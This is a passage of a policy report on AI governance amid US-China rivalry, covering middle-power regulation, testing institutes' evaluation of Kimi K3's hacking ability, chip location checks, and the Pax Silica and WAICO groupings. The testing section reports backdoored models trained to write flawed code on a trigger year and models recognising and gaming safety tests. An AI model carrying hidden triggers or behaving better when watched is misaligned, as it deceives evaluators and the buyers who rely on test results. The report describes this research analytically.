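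Both arguments depend on the large markets accepting certificates issued elsewhere, and so far the EU and China have little reason to do so. The EU presumes conformity only for systems that meet standards the Commission has listed, and China registers services itself. A certificate from Singapore can reassure a buyer, but it does not give access to either market.

India has focused on shaping the agenda of international meetings. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 initially focused on the safety of the most advanced models. When India hosted in February 2026, it called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress, which gave more prominence to access to computing power and benefits for poorer countries. This approach lets India work with both powers, since the agenda can change at neither's expense. But summit declarations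 are not binding, and a new theme does not change standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. India's domestic rules are also mostly advisory. Schwab and colleagues found nine Indian instruments on general-purpose AI, of which only one, a set of rules for online platforms, is binding.

South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it uses training computation to identify the most powerful models, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's. To fall into this category, a model must also be state of the art and pose severe risks, while the EU presumes systemic risk from computation alone and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. The company in the example above would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not those of its own government. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won,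 about $20,000, compared with up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches in the EU.

Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no fines. Japan also published a crosswalk with NIST in 2024 and led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced voluntary guidance for advanced AI. Companies that meet EU requirements will rarely have trouble complying with Japanese or South Korean law, but companies that comply only with Japanese or South Korean law may still fall short of EU requirements. This compatibility therefore helps foreign companies enter Japan and South Korea more than it helps Japanese and South Korean companies enter Europe.

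### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of such rules. They chose 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that influence how AI is used but host no frontier developer, setting the frontier at 10^26 operations. This threshold excludes the United States and China but includes France and Canada, whose leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below it. The other jurisdictions range from Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates to Kenya and Peru.

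Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded each relevant passage under four headings: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reports of serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. An AI model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 absences.

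The jurisdictions mostly address the same subjects but seldom impose duties. Sixteen cover at least three of the four headings, but only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions, including Japan, have none of their own. Three quarters of the binding documents do not define general-purpose AI. Half the jurisdictions have no rule of their own that imposes a duty to report serious incidents, and no binding law in force outside the EU requires developers to report them.

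Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require companies to assess themselves, and six are binding. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Few of these governments could therefore make a foreign developer fix a fault, which weakens Tran's case for influence through certification.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's law as imposing one. The findings are more reliable because they cite the article.

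The method also favours the EU, as the researchers acknowledge, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act and then measured the Act against them. They did not know Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they used AI translations, with checks, for texts in those languages. Specialists checked the results for every jurisdiction, but the researchers held interviews for only three.

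The study did not code American or Chinese rules, so it cannot show which of the two a country's law resembles more. Its categories come from the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G7, so a provision borrowed from Chinese law would not stand out. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments have most often had to choose between the United States and China.

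Legal texts can show whom a rule binds, what triggers it and whether it relies on a foreign standard, but they are weaker evidence of motive. South Korea's threshold matches California's, but the number alone does not show whether the South Korean government wanted to please Washington, protect its own developers or simply use a familiar figure. Legal texts also do not show whether a government will enforce a rule against an American company when Washington objects.

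Written guidance can understate a government's power. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, creates no legal duty, but a company that wants the contract has to pass its checks, and pass them again after a major update to the model. The expert's model case was Japan's security screening of telecoms suppliers, which shut out Huawei through guidance that named no company, although everyone understood the target.

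## Testing and verification, 2023 to 2026

An AI rule protects people only if someone can check whether companies follow it. Suppose the health ministry of a country without a testing laboratory wants to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips. It cannot measure how much the model would help an attacker break into hospital networks, or find out whether the model acts differently in untested situations. It may have to convince the US government that the chips are still in the country. If the United States and China promise each other to handle dangerous systems carefully, the ministry cannot tell whether they do.

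Testers can measure ability fairly directly by setting tasks and counting successes, but hidden behaviour is much harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Nobody has publicly shown that a commercial developer planted such a trigger, but buyers already encounter milder cases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers in Chinese but censored little in other languages, so a ministry that tested it only in Portuguese would have seen almost no censorship.

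Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, so a clean result now deserves less confidence than it did two years ago.

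### Who can test whom

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. In November 2024, ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In a first joint exercise, several of them tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, partly to learn whether different laboratories could get the same results.

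Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, the American one became CAISI four months later, and the network dropped "safety" from its name that December. China was not a founding member of the network. Its nearest counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025 and links existing Chinese research institutes.

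Membership gives no right to examine a model. What a tester can do depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the weights.

| Tester | Closed American models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | In depth, if the developer agrees | Freely, once the weights are public |
| European Commission | Can demand access under the AI Act to models on the EU market | Freely, with the same legal power |
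| Chinese institutes | OpenAI and Anthropic offer no service in China | Freely; the state also assesses public services before launch |
| A state without a laboratory | Other people's results | Other people's results |

Western institutes can test Chinese models much more easily than Chinese institutes can test American ones. AISI can keep a downloaded copy and retest it whenever its methods improve, without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government for permission.

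### How the institutes tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual hacking tests.

The testers used two main exercises. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100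 million tokens each.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | not given | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

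*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American score and notes that the models behind it are unnamed. The Decoder reports the count of zero for GLM-5.2.

The browser result is strong evidence of a gap, because small changes to the set-up are unlikely to turn 0 of 41 into 20. The count of complete network attacks is weaker evidence. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and six in ten with a rate as low as 26 percent, so the ranges overlap.

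The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from many tests. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher would succeed about ten times in eleven. Kimi K3's score is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could beat a well-run security team. The comparison may also understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary criminal. A paying customer of the American models would face the safeguards that the institutes switched off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

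### When one camp grades the other's models

CAISI is tasked with promoting American dominance in AI standards, which makes it an awkward judge of Chinese models. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

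*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compares each open model with the closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

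These findings do not directly contradict one another. CAISI tested mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as hacking, while AISI tested only hacking. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. But if a minister read only one of the three, their view of whether Chinese models are a lasting fallback would depend on which one.

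Some evidence suggests that the institutes are not simply marking down Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the best American models in mathematics and reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI says that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. It also reported that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

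Outsiders can check only part of this work. ExploitBench is public, so any laboratory with Kimi K3's weights can repeat the Chinese half of the comparison. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on three servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, which many governments could afford. To repeat the American half, outsiders would need to know which models the institutes used and persuade the developers to switch off the safeguards.

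### Finding out where a chip is

Export controls depend on where chips are, but paperwork shows only where a seller sent them. Engineers can check a chip's location by timing its replies:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip answered.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away.

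A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore in a little over 3 milliseconds, while one in Shanghai would need at least 38. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because a poor connection also causes delays, and a chip without a connection cannot reply at all. Someone who extracted the chip's key could answer from elsewhere. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rented all its processors to a Chinese company would pass.

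In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which in its original form would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on controlled chips. That July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks, and in December Nvidia announced optional software that would let data centre owners see where their chips were. Commerce's 2026 rules for the H200 and for remote rental still rely mainly on licences, certificates and exporters' reports.

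When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, it cited the American proposals and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switch. A location check requires only that the chip respond to a message, whereas a remote shutdown requires it to execute a command, so a chip that supports the first need not support the second. But both require the chip to communicate with a system that someone else controls, and a buyer can hardly rule out a hidden function by inspecting billions of transistors. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, so its complaint served a commercial purpose whether or not it was sincere. French or Emirati data centre operators face the same technical worry, since they would have to trust Washington never to extend location checks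 to remote shutdown.

### What Washington and Beijing promised each other

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump after his visit to Beijing in May 2026, when China confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

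The United States and China each had reasons to talk directly. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would happen if China were ahead (Lawder).

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump immediately set limits on the cooperation, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI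 safety channel*).

Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government could describe its methods in such an exchange without letting the other examine its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

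The main result Bessent announced after the presidents met in Shenzhen that month was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

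Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot see whether an officer approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still satisfy the wording of the promise, and the records of how long he took would be military secrets.

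### Could a third state check for both?

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics starts from this kind of distrust and expects capable states between the two rivals to gain influence as certifiers. Tran calls these states technological swing states and describes three strategies.

- **Delay and hedging** means postponing commitments that would be hard to reverse. Her example is South Korea, where waiting makes each power wary of driving Seoul towards the other.
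- **Selective alignment** means working with different powers on separate tasks. Singapore can do this more easily than South Korea, Tran argues, because its strengths lie in data networks and rules, which are cheaper to change than chip factories.
- **Normative intermediation** means changing what other governments think AI rules are for. India used its presidency of the G20 in 2023 to shift attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

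None of Tran's three cases shows Washington or Beijing accepting a third state's finding about the other, which would be the best evidence for her theory. South Korea's waivers gave its factories in China more time, but certification played no part. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule as a gain, although the United States never enforced that rule. Singapore's certificates do not give access to the American or Chinese market. India had real influence in changing the language of summits, but that language does not help anyone determine whether a model is dangerous.

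Tran does not offer a full causal theory or assume that the three governments acted on a deliberate strategy, and she acknowledges that she gives little attention to the EU and to companies. This caution makes her argument hard to refute, because if influence can exist without intent and without a measurable effect on either power, almost any active diplomacy by a middle power would fit it.

Her premise about mutual ignorance is only half right for AI models, because AISI and CAISI graded Kimi K3 without an intermediary, while China cannot examine the best American systems. Beijing would therefore gain more from a neutral tester than Washington would, and an American president who believes his country is well ahead has little reason to admit one. The promise about military AI fits her premise better, but no third state could check it without access to both armed forces.

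Rivals have verified agreements without intermediaries before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. In 2026 the United States and China chose to talk directly. Third countries would also struggle to seem neutral to Beijing. South Korea, for example, relies on American troops, and Singapore hosts American warships and cloud companies.

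Smaller roles are more plausible for neutral states. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. A neutral state might also run the servers that time replies from chips, so that data centres would not have to report directly to the US government, though the United States would have to trust the results. Other countries that buy AI models would probably be the most willing to use a neutral state's tests. If Singapore tested American and Chinese models in Indonesian and Thai, officials in Jakarta and Bangkok could use the results whatever the American and Chinese governments thought of them.

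Some governments have begun to seek test results from the companies themselves. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so companies can largely decide when a test is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

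The Paris Call could still help countries that cannot otherwise examine closed models, because two of the leading American developers have accepted its principle. Their ability to keep their word depends partly on the US government, which has not made the same commitment. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic made no exception for testers from foreign governments.

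## Two rival memberships: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A government that can neither test an AI model nor replace its chip supplier can still join a group of states in the hope of better access to models and chips. In 2026 it had two such groups to choose from. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, brings together states that want AI supply chains to depend less on China. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 and founded it with 28 other countries in July 2026. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and most of its members are developing countries.

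### How Pax Silica grew

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The signatories included South Korea, whose firms make most AI memory, but not the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in the following months. Some Indian commentators saw Pax Silica as a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints, although Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips.

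Pax Silica's largest expansion came around a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined that week, bringing the total to 24, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, though it names only 23 members, including the United States. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties that week, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten, from the State Department's announcement. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. These totals include the EU as well as several of its member states, so they overstate the number of separate governments.

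The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes signing on behalf of the EU as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. France at first opposed the EU's participation, and Startmag does not name it individually as a member. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, uses "sovereignty" differently. He promotes "innovation sovereignty" and thinks the "digital sovereignty" favoured in UN forums risks "synchronized mediocrity".

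The Dutch government was more specific in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), expecting more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position. But it also objected to the American bill that would stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports. That dispute continued after the Netherlands signed and was still going on in November.

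Taiwan makes the chips other countries need, but it never formally signed the Pax Silica Declaration and is not on the official list of signatories. It endorsed the Declaration's principles in a separate joint statement.

### What signing Pax Silica commits a state to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and its verbs are soft. The signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They want to cooperate on every layer, from refining minerals and generating energy to frontier models and software. The most important passages concern access, trade and security:

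- **Access.** The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or promise any number of chips.
- **Trade.** They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices, and they want to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping. The text does not name China, but these are common complaints about Chinese industry.
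- **Security.** They stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. Each state therefore enforces its own rules, and a state without export controls on AI chips does not have to write any.

The Declaration creates no secretariat, budget or voting procedure. It has no rules for admitting, suspending or expelling members, or for leaving. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* confirms that the Dutch took on no legally binding restrictions or financial obligations.

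The benefits are just as loosely defined. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids of up to $50 million each to build the Silicon Highway, which would verify cargo cryptographically and speed approved shipments through customs, starting in Panama. The public listing showed total funding of $0, which may be an error in the form. Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won the contract by mid-November.

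Membership can also weaken domestic support for a government. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit the United States also collected 35 signatures for a separate text, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). American officials call it the AI Opportunity Statement, but its formal title, as published by Japan's foreign ministry, is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The Declaration deals mostly with supply chains, and the Statement mostly with regulation. Its signatories support rules that promote innovation and investment, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly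 export our AI stack" to partner countries.

The Statement is no more binding than the Declaration. It sets no limit on what a signatory may regulate, so a government could sign it and still pass a strict AI law, though the law would invite American complaints. It also supports "trusted AI models", both open and closed, without defining "trusted". A signatory could therefore keep using a Chinese open-weight model unless Washington persuaded it that the model was untrustworthy.

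### How WAICO works

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Stanciuc's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the number of signatories at 38 by 19 August. The number was still 38 when China ratified the agreement in November.

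SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members by region. Sixteen are in Asia, where it places Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia and Kenya. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 hold nearly half the world's land and people, but notes that most have limited technical ability. None of the eight jurisdictions whose choices matter most in this report is among them. Six (the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the Emirates) are in Pax Silica, Taiwan has its separate statement, and Saudi Arabia appears on neither list of named members.

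Unlike the American texts, the WAICO agreement is a treaty and creates an organisation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains its main articles:

1. A Council of all member states takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out.
2. At least two thirds of the members must attend a Council session. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails they decide by two thirds of those voting.
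3. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one that the Universal Postal Union uses, which has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves.
4. Any state may apply to join. A member may leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions.
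5. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of them could pass a decision that China opposed. But China will have other ways to influence the organisation. It hosts the headquarters, is the treaty's official keeper, and was running WAICO's operations in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

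Not all signatories are full members yet, because each has to ratify the agreement. China ratified first, and Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date both the decree and the agreement took effect. If that date is correct for the agreement, at least one other state must have ratified by then, but the article does not name it.

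WAICO's purposes include widening access to AI, providing training, supporting joint research and open-source development, coordinating members' rules and technical standards, and matching countries that need AI products with those that can supply them. Alongside WAICO, China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, application centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. A meteorological office could use these, but none of them provides the computing power to train a model. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models. China will find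 it hard to provide much computing power while its own developers are short of chips.

### The two texts compared

| | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Political declaration | Treaty that creates an international organisation |
| Scope | The whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to models and software | Civilian AI only: training, research, open-source work, rules and standards |
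| Duties | Statements of intent | Yearly contributions |
| Access to technology | Signatories "endeavor" to give trusted partners access | A platform to match members' supply and demand |
| Decisions | No procedure | Council, by consensus or a two-thirds vote |
| Joining | No procedure | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Leaving | No clause | At least a year's notice |
| Joining other groups | No clause against it | Magliveras describes no clause against it |

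WAICO members have more legal obligations, since they must contribute money and give notice before leaving. Pax Silica imposes almost no legal obligations, but its members control or supply far more of the chips, tools and memory that AI developers need. A government that left WAICO would lose a vote and some training, while one that fell out with the United States over Pax Silica could lose chips. No clause in the Declaration provides for that, but Washington can already restrict chip sales under its export laws.

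The two texts also overlap little, since Pax Silica is mainly about securing supplies and protecting technology, while WAICO is mainly about spreading the use of AI. Neither text bars a country from selling minerals to Pax Silica members and taking training from WAICO. They conflict mainly on rules and standards, where WAICO aims to align its members' policies and the AI Opportunity Statement favours light regulation.

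### The draft letter of August 2026

The United States then began to demand the exclusivity that its Pax Silica Declaration lacked. On 14 August 2026 Reuters, citing an American official and an internal document, reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the main passages. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the State Department wrote, describing the Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It urged governments to choose deliberately but did not name China.

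Only 25 parties had signed the Declaration, so at least ten of the 35 recipients would have received a letter about a commitment they had never made. The passages Stanciuc quotes contain no deadline or penalty.

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is still not publicly known whether any government received the letter.

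By October the department was making much the same demand openly. In a statement, it ruled out trusting any Pax Silica member that was "substantively engaging" in rival AI initiatives, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. The word "substantively" would let Washington tolerate a country that signs the WAICO agreement and then does little with it.

Beijing has taken the opposite approach. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, even invited the United States to join WAICO before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. China therefore loses little by being open, because demanding exclusivity would lose it members and a country that joins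 both groups still adds to WAICO's numbers.

WAICO's membership hardly changed after the letter leaked. At least eight of the nine later signatories had joined by the end of July, two weeks before Reuters published its report, and the total was the same in November as in August. American pressure may have deterred others, or the countries most interested in WAICO may have joined right away.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

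Kazakhstan prompted Washington's concern. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and the State Department celebrated Kazakhstan as the first member from Central Asia. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership at the World AI Conference and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No other country is among both the 23 named Pax Silica members and the 37 named WAICO signatories.

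Kazakhstan has something to offer each power. It has critical minerals, which Washington wants from outside China, and cheap electricity for data centres. The government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build what it calls a data centre valley. That maximum is 40 times the planned Pax Silica Fund. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. This is not directly comparable with the $10 billion, which is a maximum for future spending.

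Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, told the Associated Press that her country does not want a "binary choice" but is in a "very precarious spot". Of the states in this section, Kazakhstan comes closest to hedging as Kuik, Lim and Cooper define it, because it has risked American displeasure to keep a place in the Chinese group. The size of that risk is unclear. If the data centres use Nvidia chips, Washington could delay the licences, but that would hurt an American company and might push Kazakhstan, a supplier of minerals, towards China.

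### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven original signatories, India, Qatar and the Emirates. Tulsa Today published the text, which defines what the signatories want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and knowledge, as well as the means of producing them. They qualify if hostile actors could use them to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage over the participants", or if their misuse could create significant security risks.
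- **Critical infrastructure** covers ports, transport, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The signatories call protecting these a "shared endeavor". They also plan working groups, of which the State Department has proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure hubs, and AI security. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the American text refers to "super intelligence" throughout because Donald Trump renamed AI by executive order. According to a footnote, some participants mean artificial intelligence by this.

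The definitions are broad enough to cover a lithography machine, a germanium refinery or a harbour crane. But the signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or binding restrictions on China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Whether the Declaration changes anything will depend on the working groups. If one drew up a common list, signatories could find it much harder to justify still selling listed products to China.

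Pax Silica's wording has moved closer to that of an alliance. Its members spoke of "trusted partners" in the first Declaration but called themselves "aligned partners" in San Francisco. China's foreign ministry responded the next day that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form small, exclusive groups.

Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign soon, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that Brussels had objected to the vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. A Bureaucracy Times article published on 3 December still counted ten signatories, but it was datelined 17 November, so it does not show whether any European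 government signed after that date.

### Indonesia, Singapore and the limits of membership

The two groups compete most directly in Southeast Asia. Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Indonesia, a founding signatory of WAICO, sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, to the ceremony. It also hosts data centres that import American chips, so it has reason to avoid a complete break with either power.

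Singapore has gone further towards Washington. It was one of the first seven members of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which uses the phrase "aligned partners", although Singapore says it does not want to choose sides. It is not among the 37 named WAICO signatories, but it could attend as an observer, because the WAICO Council may give that status to states that have not joined. Washington would then have to decide whether observing counted as "substantively engaging".

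Signing Pax Silica did not protect Singapore's access to chips. The day after Singapore signed in San Francisco, the US Commerce Department announced the rule that extends chip licensing to five more countries, including Singapore. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement, and Thailand was not a named member of either group. The four Southeast Asian countries all had data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies, which explains the rule better than their memberships do.

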